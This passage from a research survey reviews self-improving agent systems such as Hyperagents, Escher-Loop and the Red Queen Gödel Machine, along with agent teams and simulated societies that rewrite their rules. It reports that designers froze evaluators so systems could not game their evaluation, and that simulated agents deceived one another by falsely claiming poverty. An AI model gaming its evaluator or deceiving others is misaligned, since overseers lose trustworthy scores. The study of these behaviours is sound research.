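Programs that edit their own methods are much older than language models. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, a program of the early 1980s that could modify and test its own rules of thumb for solving problems. It relied heavily on its user to interpret its output and remove unproductive rules by hand. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would help. For most practical programs,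 nobody knows how to produce such a proof.

The first searches for agent designs using language models kept the improvement procedure fixed. In Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), one unchanging agent writes other agents as code, tests them on a benchmark and uses the results to write new ones. GPTSwarm represents a group of agents as a graph and automatically optimizes the connections, and AFlow searches for a good workflow built from predefined operations.

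*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) removes the separate designer. It starts with a simple coding agent that reads the logs of its own failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system tests changes on a benchmark, whereas Schmidhuber's design required a proof. After 80 rounds, the best agent fixed 50% of the software bugs in a sample from SWE-bench, up from 20% at the start. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

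The agent had given itself more precise editing tools, and had begun to attempt a task several times and use another model call to choose the best attempt. These changes worked with another model too. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the original model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. The archive was also useful, because the best agent's line of descent twice passed through a version that scored below its parent.

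The Darwin Gödel Machine works because fixing software and editing one's own code happen to require the same skill. An agent that got better at writing poetry would not get better at rewriting itself. The system also used a human-written prompt, which the agent could not edit, to turn the logs into an instruction about what to improve.

### Searching over roles and links

Several systems from 2026 search over designs for whole teams. *EvoMAS* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents a team as a graph of agents, each with a model, a prompt and a set of tools. A mutation changes one type of component, for example by rewriting prompts or redirecting links. A crossover combines the agents of two parents and keeps the links from one. The evolved teams correctly answered 58.7% of the problems in BBEH, a difficult reasoning benchmark, compared with 48.2% for an earlier method that evolves individual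 agents. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the system fixed 79.1% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified.

EvoMAS chooses between teams without seeing the correct answers. It uses the reward

*R = quality − β × (tokens + 1,000 × seconds)*

where a language model acts as judge and supplies the quality score. The judge can adapt its criteria to the task, but the formula stays the same. One second of waiting always counts as much as 1,000 tokens, and *β* fixes how much quality the search will give up to save either. A shop's chat service and a hospital might want very different values of *β*. EvoMAS can rebuild the entire team for either of them, but someone else has to notice that the trade-off is wrong.

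*MANTA* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes the team while it is working. A planner chooses the roles and links for a task, and the agents work for one turn. An auditor then checks the record for signs of trouble, such as an overloaded agent or a missing check. If it finds a serious one, the planner may make up to three small changes before the final turn. These can add an agent, change a link or change what an agent can see.

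MANTA averaged 74.0% over five benchmarks, ahead of ADAS at 68.2%, but on the office tasks of WorkBench it scored 43.3% and ADAS scored 66.7%. Each benchmark had only 30 questions, which the researchers ran three times. The planner's initial choice of team contributed more than the repairs did, so much of the gain came from fitting the structure to the task in advance, as contingency theory recommends.

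The MANTA experiments complicate the earlier evidence for that theory. Kim and colleagues had found that every kind of team did much worse than a single agent on PlanCraft, a set of Minecraft planning tasks. In the MANTA experiments, which used a different model and differently built teams, a single agent scored 61.1% and most of the fixed teams scored over 70%. The best structure evidently depends on the agents as well as the task.

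MANTA is also unusual because it never learns from the benchmark's results. It keeps a playbook of lessons and labels a run "procedurally clean" if the auditor raised no flags and the agents reached a firm consensus. The auditor may add a kind of flag that the designers did not list if it can cite evidence in the record. This is a small step towards revising a standard, because a new kind of flag changes what the team treats as an error, but it applies only to how the agents work together. A run in which the agents agree on a wrong answer without any visible trouble still counts as clean, and the agents cannot change that rule.

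In *CollabFlow* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a "director" model assembles each team from agents with fixed profiles, links them, and chooses one of three protocols for each link. The protocols control how often agents compare evidence. An answer that has passed an executable test has a strength of 2, one supported by a retrieved document has 1, and a bare assertion has 0. An agent gives up its own answer outright only when the other agent's is stronger by 2.

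After each round, the system retrains the director with a reward that multiplies the answer's score by the team's past success rate and by a discount for complicated structures. The success rate is (*s* + ½)/(*n* + 1) for *s* successes in *n* attempts. A team that succeeded in 8 of 10 earlier attempts therefore has a rate of 8.5/11, or 0.77, while one that succeeded in 2 of 10 has a rate of 0.23. If the two teams are equally simple and give the same correct answer, the director's reward for the second team is less than a third of its reward for the first.

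The director is then meant to choose teams in proportion to their rewards. With rewards of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, it would pick the three teams 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of the time, which keeps several teams in use. Huang and colleagues call the reward partly self-generated because it draws on the system's own records. Like Cyert and March's aspiration level, the reward can keep changing indefinitely without anyone questioning what counts as a good answer.

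The agents that carry out the work in CollabFlow do not learn, and *MetaAgent-X* (2026) treats this as a limit on what such systems can achieve. It trains the model that designs the team together with the models that work in it. That makes more of the system adjustable, but in all of these systems people still wrote the method of adjustment.

### Hyperagents

In Hyperagents, the system can also change its method of improvement. A hyperagent is a single program that combines a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which proposes changes. The meta agent can edit the whole program, including itself. In the first version, the meta agent's only instruction was to modify any part of the code, and the task agent made one call to a language model and returned the result. The search otherwise works like the Darwin Gödel Machine's.

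Zhang and colleagues used four kinds of task:

- programming exercises from Polyglot;
- paper review, in which the agent reads a machine learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it;
- robot training, in which the agent writes a reward function for teaching a simulated four-legged robot to move;
- grading solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, which they reserved for testing whether improvements carry over to a new field.

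In programming, the system's score on the full benchmark rose from 0.084 to 0.267, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. The results from paper review and robot training are more informative, because being good at those tasks does not make an agent good at editing code. In robot training, the agents practised writing reward functions for walking and were tested on writing one that made the robot raise its body as high as possible. The table shows the median test score over five runs.

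| System | Paper review | Robot training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

Freezing the meta agent or removing the archive eliminated most of Hyperagents' progress. Hyperagents' lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant, but it reached that level without hand adaptation.

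The rise from 0 to 0.710 in paper review overstates how much the agent improved at judging papers. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and an agent that accepted nearly every paper was right about half the time. Roughly the first 0.5 therefore came from learning to format answers correctly.

The meta agents also built tools for their own use. One wrote a performance tracker that compares recent scores with older ones. Another began keeping notes in a file. It recorded that generation 55 of the reviewer was accurate but too harsh, that generation 64 was better balanced, and that generation 66 had become far too lenient, accepting 94% of papers. It then planned a new version that would reject between 55% and 65%.

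Zhang and colleagues tested whether such changes made the meta agents better at improving things in general by moving them to mathematics grading. They took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robot training, froze their meta agents, and gave each one 50 rounds to produce a better grader. They also transferred each part of the hyperagents separately.

| What they transferred | Median gain after 50 rounds |
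|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

This is good evidence that the improvement procedure itself had improved, since the meta agent accounts for almost all of the gain. Meta agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing in the same test. However, the task agents again started from zero because of their output format, so the meta agents may have learned, in part, how to repair answers that the evaluator cannot read.

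The advantage also shrank over time. In a longer test of 200 rounds, in which the meta agents could keep changing, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those starting from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. Earlier experience seems to have sped up the search without clearly improving the final score.

### What Hyperagents kept fixed

*Hyperagents* lists the parts that the system could not edit: the evaluator, the task data, the underlying language model, the number of rounds and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues kept these fixed for safety, to prevent the system from gaming its evaluation, and to make the runs comparable. Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds, and they suggest this may be because the tasks and evaluation were fixed.

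In a separate experiment, the system could rewrite the selection rule, which started as random choice. In every run, the meta agents soon added a bonus for designs that the search had rarely tried, rediscovering a well-known technique. The average test score across paper review and robot training was 0.428 with random selection, 0.491 with the rules the system wrote, and 0.532 with the handwritten rule, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The selection rule affects which designs get another chance, so rewriting it changes a norm of the search, but the new rules still ranked designs largely by the old score.

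A system that is allowed to edit its own improvement procedure may still leave it unchanged. *SelfImprove-Bench* (2026) reports a run of Hyperagents on a task called Combat in which the system could edit everything but kept no changes to its meta agent, the part that makes the improvements. The run still scored 1.433, compared with 0.751 for the unmodified DeepSeek agent software in the same test. In variants that explicitly invited changes to the improvement procedure, such changes made up between 20.5% and 45.2% of those kept.

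*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) proposes a stricter criterion, under which a new method of improvement counts as adopted only if it governs later attempts. To show that the new method is better, researchers should compare it with the old one from the same starting point and on the same budget. The transfer test comes close to this comparison. All the meta agents had 50 rounds, but the evolved ones could make more model calls per round, so their budgets were not equal.

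Later projects have built on Hyperagents without making its evaluator editable. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) keeps Hyperagents' evaluation protocols and its rule for choosing parents. *MetaShare* (2026) criticizes ranking each agent by a single number, because the number does not show which change helped or hurt. It adds a shared record of the modifications agents have tried and whether each one worked. This makes the feedback more informative, but the score still determines which modifications are recorded as successes.

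### Escher-Loop

*Escher-Loop* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites two works on organizational learning theory, Argyris's 1977 article and his 1978 book with Schön, for the observation that a successful organization "evolves its internal structure and decision-making logic". Both this observation and the system itself leave out the values that the structure serves, which are also part of the theory.

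Escher-Loop maintains two populations. Task agents are programs that try to solve a problem. Optimizer agents are programs that write prompts telling a language model how to improve other programs. Since an optimizer is itself a program, an optimizer can also work on optimizers. Each round has five steps:

1. The system picks several optimizers and several task agents, favouring those with high ratings or scores.
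2. Each optimizer reads the same task agents and writes a new one.
3. The scoring function *f* scores the new task agents.
4. The system compares the scores in pairs and updates the optimizers' ratings.
5. One optimizer reads a sample of the others and writes a new optimizer, whose starting rating comes from theirs.

Escher-Loop rates optimizers relative to one another because the task agents keep getting better. An optimizer that raised a score from 0.3 to 0.6 early on may be worse than one that later raised it from 0.95 to 0.96. The system uses Elo ratings, which chess organizations use to rank players. Each initial optimizer starts at 1,200. Under the usual formula, with the system's step size of 32, the winner of a comparison between two optimizers at that rating gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. An optimizer rated 1,300 would gain only about 12 points for beating one rated 1,200,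 but lose about 20 if beaten.

Liu and colleagues tested the system on three geometric problems. In the first, a version of the kissing number problem, a program looks for as many points as possible in 11 dimensions, with none too far from the centre and no two too close together. In the second, it packs 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. In the third, the Heilbronn problem, it places 11 points in a triangle to maximize the area of the smallest triangle formed by any three of them.

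Each score is the result divided by a reference value from the earlier system AlphaEvolve. Escher-Loop's best programs scored 0.98, 1.00 and 1.00, matching the reference on two problems and falling short on the first, with 582 points instead of 593. Its peak scores were higher on all three problems than those of OpenEvolve, an open-source system with a handwritten optimizer, although OpenEvolve reached high scores quickly on the Heilbronn problem. Each run had a budget equivalent to ten million output tokens.

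Each ablation removed one part of the system. The table gives each ablated version's best score, averaged over three runs.

| Version | Kissing number | Circle packing |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten optimizer (OpenEvolve) | 0.786 | 0.961 |
| Best evolved optimizer, frozen | 0.925 | 0.973 |
| Fixed pool of 50 optimizers | 0.568 | 0.988 |
| Evolving optimizers with equal ratings | 0.811 | 0.969 |
| Evolving optimizers with random ratings | 0.739 | 0.964 |
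| Escher-Loop | 0.963 | 0.987 |

On the kissing number problem, letting optimizers rewrite one another helped little unless their ratings reflected their results. With equal or random ratings, the evolving population did about as well as the handwritten optimizer. A frozen copy of the best optimizer got most of the way to the full system's score, although it benefited from all the computation already used to evolve it. On circle packing, a fixed pool of optimizers did as well as the full system, so the evidence for rewriting the optimizers comes mainly from one problem and a handful of runs.

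The evolved optimizers found sensible strategies. Some learned to detect stalled progress and look at a more varied set of earlier programs. Others changed their instructions according to whether the search was exploring, recovering from a setback or refining a good solution.

The algorithm takes the scoring function *f* as an input and never changes it. This function affects both populations, because it scores the task agents and those scores decide the contests between optimizers. The standard for optimizers keeps rising, but only because their competitors get better by the same measure. For these problems there is no obvious reason to change the scoring function, since a program that packed circles to look attractive, for example, would be solving a different problem.

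### What each system can and cannot rewrite

The table compares the systems by what they can edit and by who decided what a good result is.

| System | What it may rewrite | What stays fixed | Who set the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | Agents, written as code | The agent that designs them; the benchmark | Researchers |
| AFlow | The workflow | The available operations; the benchmark | Researchers |
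| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own code | The language model, the prompt that proposes improvements, the selection rule and the benchmark | Researchers |
| EvoMAS | Roles, prompts, models, tools and links | The search steps and the reward formula | Researchers wrote the formula, and a model judges quality |
| MANTA | Roles, links, working order, access to information and its playbook | The task, the limit on agents and the definition of a clean run | Researchers defined a clean run, and a model audits it |
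| CollabFlow | Team members, links and the choice of protocols | Agent profiles, the list of protocols and the reward formula | Researchers wrote the formula, which uses the system's own records |
| Hyperagents | The task agent and the meta agent | The language model, tasks, evaluator, number of rounds and usually the selection rule | Researchers |
| Escher-Loop | Task agents and optimizers | The scoring function and the rating method | Researchers, using AlphaEvolve's reference values |

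*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) treats the difference between the upper rows and the last two as the important one. Its test is whether a retained change alters how the system produces its next improvement. This is a good way to tell whether the system is learning to learn, but a system could pass while pursuing a worthless goal, just as Bateson's subjects got better at memorizing nonsense syllables.

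### Is rewriting the improver double-loop learning?

All eight systems engage in single-loop learning with respect to the standard their designers gave them. Hyperagents and Escher-Loop add what Bateson called deutero-learning, because their methods of finding improvements also improve.

There are good reasons to call this double-loop learning. Argyris and Schön classed organizational deutero-learning as a kind of double-loop learning, and a hyperagent that gives itself a memory and a performance tracker has changed the conditions in which it learns. An improvement procedure also has its own norms about which failures deserve attention and what a good change looks like, and a meta agent that edits itself can revise those norms.

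The best example comes from a paper-review run in which the reviewer accepted 99% of papers and predicted the conference's decision correctly only 49% of the time. A meta agent added code that treats such lopsided verdicts as a fault in themselves and reports them to later meta agents. After the correction, accuracy rose to 63%. The system had used evidence to identify a new kind of error and had changed its later behaviour in response. For the reviewing agent, this was as much a change of goal as the support team's decision to count only tickets that stay closed.

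The argument works at that level but not for the system as a whole. The system kept the new norm because it raised accuracy, and nothing in the system can change the standard from accuracy to something else. Suppose a meta agent concluded that the conferences had wrongly rejected 10 papers out of 100, and changed the reviewer to accept them. The reviewer's score would fall from, say, 0.71 to 0.61. If the three best designs averaged 0.65 and both versions had the same number of copies, the selection rule would make the old version 1.6 times as likely to become a parent. At the end of the search, the system would also put forward the old version.

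The meta agent could write its objection in its notes, where it would be an espoused theory, but the search would still reward agreement with the conferences. Zhang and colleagues accept this consequence, warning that their system will optimize for any bias in a benchmark and may make it worse. They list evaluators among the parts that a future version might change, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine already changes them.

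Deutero-learning is therefore the more accurate name for what Hyperagents and Escher-Loop do. Whether the missing second loop matters depends on the task. In circle packing, there is no need to question the goal of maximizing the sum of the radii. But past acceptance decisions are a doubtful standard for a reviewer, and a better improvement procedure will only make the reviewer follow them more closely.

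## Agent systems that rewrite their working rules and norms

Developers usually maintain the instructions for a team of agents by hand, adding a line when the agents repeat a mistake. Some researchers now let the agents write these lines themselves, and others have built simulated societies in which agents pass laws.

### Ways of working and things owed

Many written rules are means to an end. *Admitted Is Not Effective* (Gullstrand Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält, 2026) describes a coding pipeline that wrote rules for itself. One rule requires agents to add new keywords for a database dialect only to the part of the program that handles that dialect. The rule is worth keeping if it leads to better code, and a team that finds a better method should drop it.

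Other rules state what is acceptable or what someone is owed. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) simulates an orchard where apples grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. One norm forbids agents to take apples from someone else's territory, and another obliges them to pay the river's cleaner within 30 time steps. The paper defines these norms separately from each agent's own reward, so an agent can owe the cleaner even if it wants to keep everything it has.

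Only a change to the second kind of rule could be double-loop learning, because only that kind determines what counts as wrong. If the orchard's agents decide that nobody owes the cleaner anything, an agent that doesn't pay is no longer doing wrong. But a misplaced keyword is still a fault after the coding team drops its keyword rule.

Even then it is only a candidate, because a norm can also be a means to another goal. The agents may pay the cleaner only because a dirty river leads to fewer apples. A rule's wording isn't enough to tell the difference either. "Never delete a failing test" could be advice about debugging or a norm about honesty. An observer could tell which by watching whether the team drops the rule when deleting tests would raise its score.

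### A coding pipeline that holds retrospectives

Software teams often hold retrospectives, meetings where they discuss what went wrong and agree on changes. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues built a version for AI agents and tested it in a pre-registered study, whose plan they published before collecting the results.

Their pipeline handles one reported problem at a time and produces a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code. One agent plans the change, a second writes it, a third reviews it, and a fourth fixes or declines to fix each issue the reviewer raises. All four run on the same open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

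The learning loop has separate steps for observing, proposing rule changes and admitting them. The Review agent observes by commenting on each pull request. After every ten pull requests, a Retrospective agent reads the comments, the plans, the fixes and the tests the agents ran. It can propose to add, replace, merge or delete working rules for the planning, writing and fixing agents. Each proposal must cite at least two review comments, or one comment and one entry in the record of earlier decisions.

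A third agent, the Notary, decides which proposed rules to admit. Automatic checks first confirm that the cited comments exist and that the proposed rule doesn't copy six consecutive words from the reviewer's instructions. A language model then judges whether the comments show the same problem in two different changes, and whether the new rule contradicts or duplicates an old one. The Notary records every decision with its reason, and the Retrospective agent is given the latest rejections before it proposes another rule.

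Gullstrand Heander and colleagues ran the loop twice on each of two Python projects, sqlglot and dvc. Each run covered 100 problems and ten retrospectives, so the four runs produced 400 pull requests. They then ran the pipeline on 60 new problems from each project, with the original rules and again with the rules from the end of each run. This added 480 pull requests, for a total of 880.

The Retrospective agent made 89 proposals and the Notary admitted 55, of which 46 were new rules, five were mergers, four were replacements and none were deletions. The Notary worked as a filter for unsupported proposals. Of the 34 it rejected, 25 had too little evidence behind them, eight cited comments that did not exist, and one contradicted an existing rule.

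The new rules made no measurable difference to the held-out problems, as the next table shows. Each column covers 240 pull requests.

| Held-out result | Original rules | Rules after ten retrospectives |
|---|---|---|
| Review comments | 114 | 100 |
| Problems solved, according to hidden tests | 62 | 56 |
| Median tokens | 1.53 million | 1.57 million |
| Median time | 21.5 minutes | 22.5 minutes |
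| Planning sessions cut off for spiralling | 71 | 52 |

The drop of 14 comments is smaller than the 15-comment difference between two sqlglot runs that used identical rules. The small fall in problems solved could easily be chance (*p* = 0.21). The fall in planning sessions that a safeguard had to cut off looks more promising, but it is not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

### Why evidence of a problem did not produce a useful rule

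The Notary checked whether a problem had occurred, but nobody checked whether the proposed rule would prevent it. Two comments about misplaced keywords show that the agents made this mistake twice, but leave open whether an agent will follow a rule about keywords, whether following it will help, and whether the problem is common enough to matter on the next 60 tasks.

There were also very few comments to learn from. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues had expected about six per pull request, based on an earlier study, but got 0.45. A typical retrospective therefore had four or five comments, and a proposal usually needed two of them.

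The agents may also have ignored some of the rules. To test this, Gullstrand Heander and colleagues added two artificial ones. One required a comment in every file the agents changed, and they followed it in 65% of files. They followed a similar rule about every function in only 16% of functions. Nobody knows how often they followed the rules they had learned, because 65% of those are instructions to "verify" something, and verifying leaves no trace in the code.

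The lack of deletions has a similar explanation. The record gave the reason for admitting each rule but not what happened after it was admitted, so neither agent had grounds for removing one. They also had no need to save space, because the longest set of rules reached 820 tokens and the limit was 3,000 for each stage of the pipeline.

Gullstrand Heander and colleagues recommend testing each rule as a hypothesis by repeating some of the pull requests with and without it, and keeping the rule only if the results improve. That seems right, but it would take many runs. They estimate that, because the reviewer leaves so few comments, detecting a change of 0.2 comments per pull request would take about 225 pairs of runs for each version of the rules, while each retrospective covers ten pull requests.

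The study does not rule out that such loops can help. It used one fairly small model, and 103 of the 120 held-out problems had the same test result in all four attempts, which left few problems where better rules could have shown an effect. But its result fits an experiment by Christoph Treude and Sebastian Baltes, cited by Gullstrand Heander and colleagues, in which the coding agent Claude Code proposed changes to its own setup after a session. Of the seven changes Treude and Baltes could evaluate, two eliminated the targeted behaviour, one reduced it and four had no effect.

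### The reviewer that nobody could question

Throughout the study, the Review agent's comments were the pipeline's main evidence of what counted as a fault. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues froze this agent's instructions and hid them from every other agent. The loop could rewrite how the team planned, wrote and fixed code, but not the standard by which the reviewer judged it. Even if all 55 edits had worked perfectly, the pipeline would have become better at meeting the same standard, which is single-loop learning.

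That standard was a large part of the problem. The reviewer commented on only 284 of the 681 pull requests that later failed the hidden tests. It also made far fewer design comments than the four separate reviewers in the earlier study (0.08 per pull request instead of 3.48), partly because its instructions required it to tie each one to a concrete consequence. The Retrospective agent could not discover this because it saw neither the hidden tests nor the reviewer's instructions.

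Freezing the reviewer was still sensible because it kept the agents from gaming the reviewer and made the results comparable, which is also why Hyperagents had a fixed evaluator. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues questioned the standard themselves after the run and suggested adding a separate reviewer for design.

### Changing a norm to meet an objective

Researchers were studying how to revise norms in groups of software agents well before language models could write them. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018), in *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, write a norm as a tuple:

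*n = (condition; obligation or prohibition; deadline; sanction)*

The norm applies when its condition holds and lapses at its deadline. A replacement is a relaxation if fewer possible courses of events violate it than violated the original, and a strengthening if more do. Any other replacement is an alteration, such as giving priority on a narrow road to cars from the other direction.

In one example from Dell'Anna and colleagues, a 10-kilometre road has a speed limit of 15 km/h and a fine of €10,000 for speeding. The designer wants no car to spend more than 35 minutes on the road, but a driver who obeys the limit needs at least 40 minutes, so the norm defeats the objective. Dell'Anna and colleagues suggest several ways to resolve this conflict.

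| Norm | Fine | Time on the road for drivers who obey |
|---|---|---|
| Never above 15 km/h (original) | €10,000 | At least 40 minutes |
| Never above 20 km/h | €10,000 | At least 30 minutes |
| Never above 15 km/h in the first half | €10,000 | At least 20 minutes, plus the second half at any speed |
| Never above 15 km/h in heavy traffic | €10,000 | At least 40 minutes in heavy traffic, any time otherwise |
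| Never above 15 km/h | €5 | At least 40 minutes, but more drivers will speed |

The limit, the place where it applies and the fine all change, but the 35-minute objective is the same in every row. A driver doing 18 km/h breaks the original norm but complies with the second, so drivers' obligations have changed. For the designer, though, the speed limit was a means to quick journeys, so revising it is single-loop learning.

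The €5 fine is the oddest of these solutions because it works only if drivers break the rule. The 15 km/h limit then becomes the espoused theory, and the theory-in-use is that anyone in a hurry may go faster for €5.

Dell'Anna and colleagues acknowledge that a system's objectives also change, but their method takes the objective as given. They also assume that the designer knows the reason for each norm, and the method could do harm if the designer doesn't. For example, if the town set the limit at 15 km/h because children cross the road on the way to school, a program that monitors only journey times would raise the limit and report success. To revise the goal, someone would have to ask whether a 35-minute journey is worth the danger to the children.

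### Agents that make their own laws

Agents can come to share norms without a procedure for making them. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's orchard, an agent that sees others repeatedly act against their own interests infers that they are following a norm and starts to comply. Newcomers learn the norms this way, so the norms survive after all the experienced agents have died. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) instead simulates farms that each revise their own list of principles using only the latest round's history, and new farms inherit the list of the farm that won them. A principle can therefore spread because the farm that held it prospered, whether or not any other farm agreed to it.

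A vote leaves a clearer record of who wanted to change what. Three experiments from 2026 let language-model agents vote on rules. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran simulated towns of ten agents for 15 days. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) had six agents write rules for three games. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) had five agents share a fishery.

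| | Akkil and colleagues | Niranjani and colleagues | Rehm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can propose | Any agent at the town hall | Any agent, up to two amendments every ten turns | Any agent, one law per round |
| Votes needed | 70% | A majority | A majority |
| What agents can go on | Their memories and current needs | A summary of the group's results and their own contributions | The state of the fishery and a preview of the law's effects |
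| Who enforces the rules | Nobody | Nobody | The program carries out each law |

The towns produced the most legislation but the least evidence that it had any effect. The agents in a town run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 58 proposals, cast 98% of their 332 votes in favour, and added 32 articles to their constitution, including one on a tax on inaction. A town with a mixture of models added 15 articles, and one run on Gemini 3 Flash added 12. The towns run on Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5-mini added none before all their agents died.

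The agents had reasons to legislate besides the failures of the old rules. Their instructions stated that getting a proposal accepted would replenish their "influence", one of the needs they had to look after, and several roles came with orders to propose laws. But the instructions were the same in every town, so they cannot explain why the Claude agents legislated so much more than the others.

In *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs*, Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield (2024) treat knowing a norm and conforming to it as separate abilities. Akkil and colleagues measured neither for the new articles. The Claude town never had any violence, theft or arson, so its laws could not have reduced those crimes. But its original rules banned deception, and Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 cases of it, mostly agents who begged for credits while falsely claiming to have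 none. Enforcement might not have helped much. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt the town with Grok agents to test an enforcement system they had helped design. They found that sanctions did not change the behaviour of the agents who received them.

Niranjani and colleagues can say more about results because they compared groups with and without rules. In their public goods game, each of six players receives ten tokens a round and decides how many to put into a pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally among the players. If everyone contributes everything, each player gets 15 tokens back. If one player contributes nothing and the others contribute everything, that player ends up with 22.5 tokens and the others with 12.5 each. Every ten rounds, an overseer removes the poorest player.

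Some groups had no rules, some wrote their own, and some received rules from an automated search. The search followed *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), which treats writing norms as an optimization problem. The search used the game with a multiplier of 1.5, and Niranjani and colleagues then applied the resulting rules to games with lower multipliers. The score below rewards wealth and survival and deducts points for spending on punishment.

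| Multiplier | No rules | Rules the agents wrote | Rules from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The search found the rule "contribute ten tokens", which works very well at a multiplier of 1.5 but very badly at 0.75, when each player puts in ten tokens and gets 7.5 back. Groups that wrote their own rules did somewhat better than groups without rules at every multiplier. This is weaker evidence that groups can revise their rules than it looks, because each group started with no rules and saw its multiplier from the beginning, so none had to notice that conditions had changed and repeal a rule that used to work.

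None of the 30 groups that wrote their own rules, across all three games, proposed that members should pay to punish one another, but the search found such a rule. Niranjani and colleagues think self-governing groups are reluctant to punish their own members, and that this explains much of the difference in scores. But the players never used the punishment rule. The paper's appendix defines conflict in this game as the share of tokens spent on punishment, and conflict was zero in every run. The threat of punishment may still have had some effect. The reluctance is also not universal. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that agents in another experiment developed metanorms, which are norms about punishing those who fail to punish, through conversation alone.

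In 29 of the 30 groups, the final rules did include penalties of another kind, fines or deductions that someone else was supposed to impose "automatically". Nothing in the program imposed them, so the agents read the rules and decided whether to comply. In a game played on a grid, one group guaranteed every member a minimum share of resources so that penalties would not eliminate anyone, but the overseer still removed an agent every ten turns, which no amendment could stop.

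Rehm solved the enforcement problem by having agents write laws as short computer programs. The software tests each proposal on a copy of the fishery, shows voters a preview and, if the proposal passes, runs it in every later round. Agents proposed 2,171 laws in the main experiment and enacted 531. When fish were plentiful, 75% of groups with lawmaking lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving, compared with 52.5% of groups without it, though the difference is not significant after correction for multiple tests. A catch limit enforced by software changes behaviour by making overfishing impossible, so the change is weak evidence that the agents have come to think overfishing is wrong.

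In a harder test, the lake could sustain a catch of only 28 fish a round, enough to feed four of the five agents at seven fish each. Lawmaking barely helped, raising the share of groups that survived intact from zero to 2.5%. Agents often drafted laws to expel members but almost never passed one that named the member to be expelled.

Rehm then took one law from a run and varied only when it would take effect and what the voters saw. The law passed 8% of the time when the preview named the agent it would remove, and 55% when the removal would come later and the preview named nobody. Two-thirds of the voters on the deferred version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so most had noticed it. On another ballot, 91% of agents given a sentence about duty to the community accepted their own removal when fish were scarce, compared with 2.5% of those given a sentence about self-interest.

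The evidence about the lake was the same on all these ballots, so it cannot explain the swings in the vote. If an agent votes to expel a colleague after reading one sentence but would have voted the other way after reading another, it has probably not revised its view of what members owe one another. In every version, more than 90% of ballots recorded an ethical concern about the removal, whichever way the agent voted.

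The legislatures also could not change how many votes a decision required. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) defines a constitution as a set of higher-order rules that govern how a society makes, amends and repeals its ordinary rules, and that are harder to change. By that definition, the players and the fishers wrote only ordinary laws. Both groups could fine a member, and the fishers could also expel one.

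## Agent systems that replace their own evaluators

The agents in Rehm's fishery could change the catch limit but not the number of votes a law needed. Most self-designing systems have a similar boundary, because people write the test that scores the work. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing so far to an engineered second loop, a system that replaces some of its own evaluators while it runs.

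The name comes from the biologist Leigh Van Valen's 1973 Red Queen hypothesis that a species must keep adapting because the species around it adapt too. In this system, agents that write papers or proofs improve alongside the agents that judge them.

### How a new evaluator takes over

Each design in the archive is a hyperagent with several task agents. In the version for scientific papers, one task agent writes papers and another reviews them. A reviewer from the archive can become the evaluator that scores all the writers, which is not possible in Hyperagents.

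The search runs in periods called epochs:

1. The system freezes one reviewer as the evaluator for the epoch.
2. Meta agents produce new designs, and the frozen reviewer accepts or rejects the papers that each design's writer produces.
3. The reviewers in these designs take a separate test on the anchor, a fixed set of examples that people have already judged. For paper review, the anchor is 100 machine learning papers, half of which conferences accepted.
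4. At a checkpoint, the system compares the current evaluator with its challengers, using only their results on the anchor. The best one serves for the next epoch, and the current evaluator keeps its place in a tie.
5. If the evaluator changes, the system erases every score that depended on the old one. It keeps the anchor results, which don't depend on any evaluator.

Freezing the evaluator during each epoch keeps the acceptance standard constant, so the search can compare designs fairly. Checkpoints come at powers of two, such as after 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 evaluations, so later evaluators stay in use longer.

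To compare reviewers, the system uses a cautious estimate of each one's accuracy:

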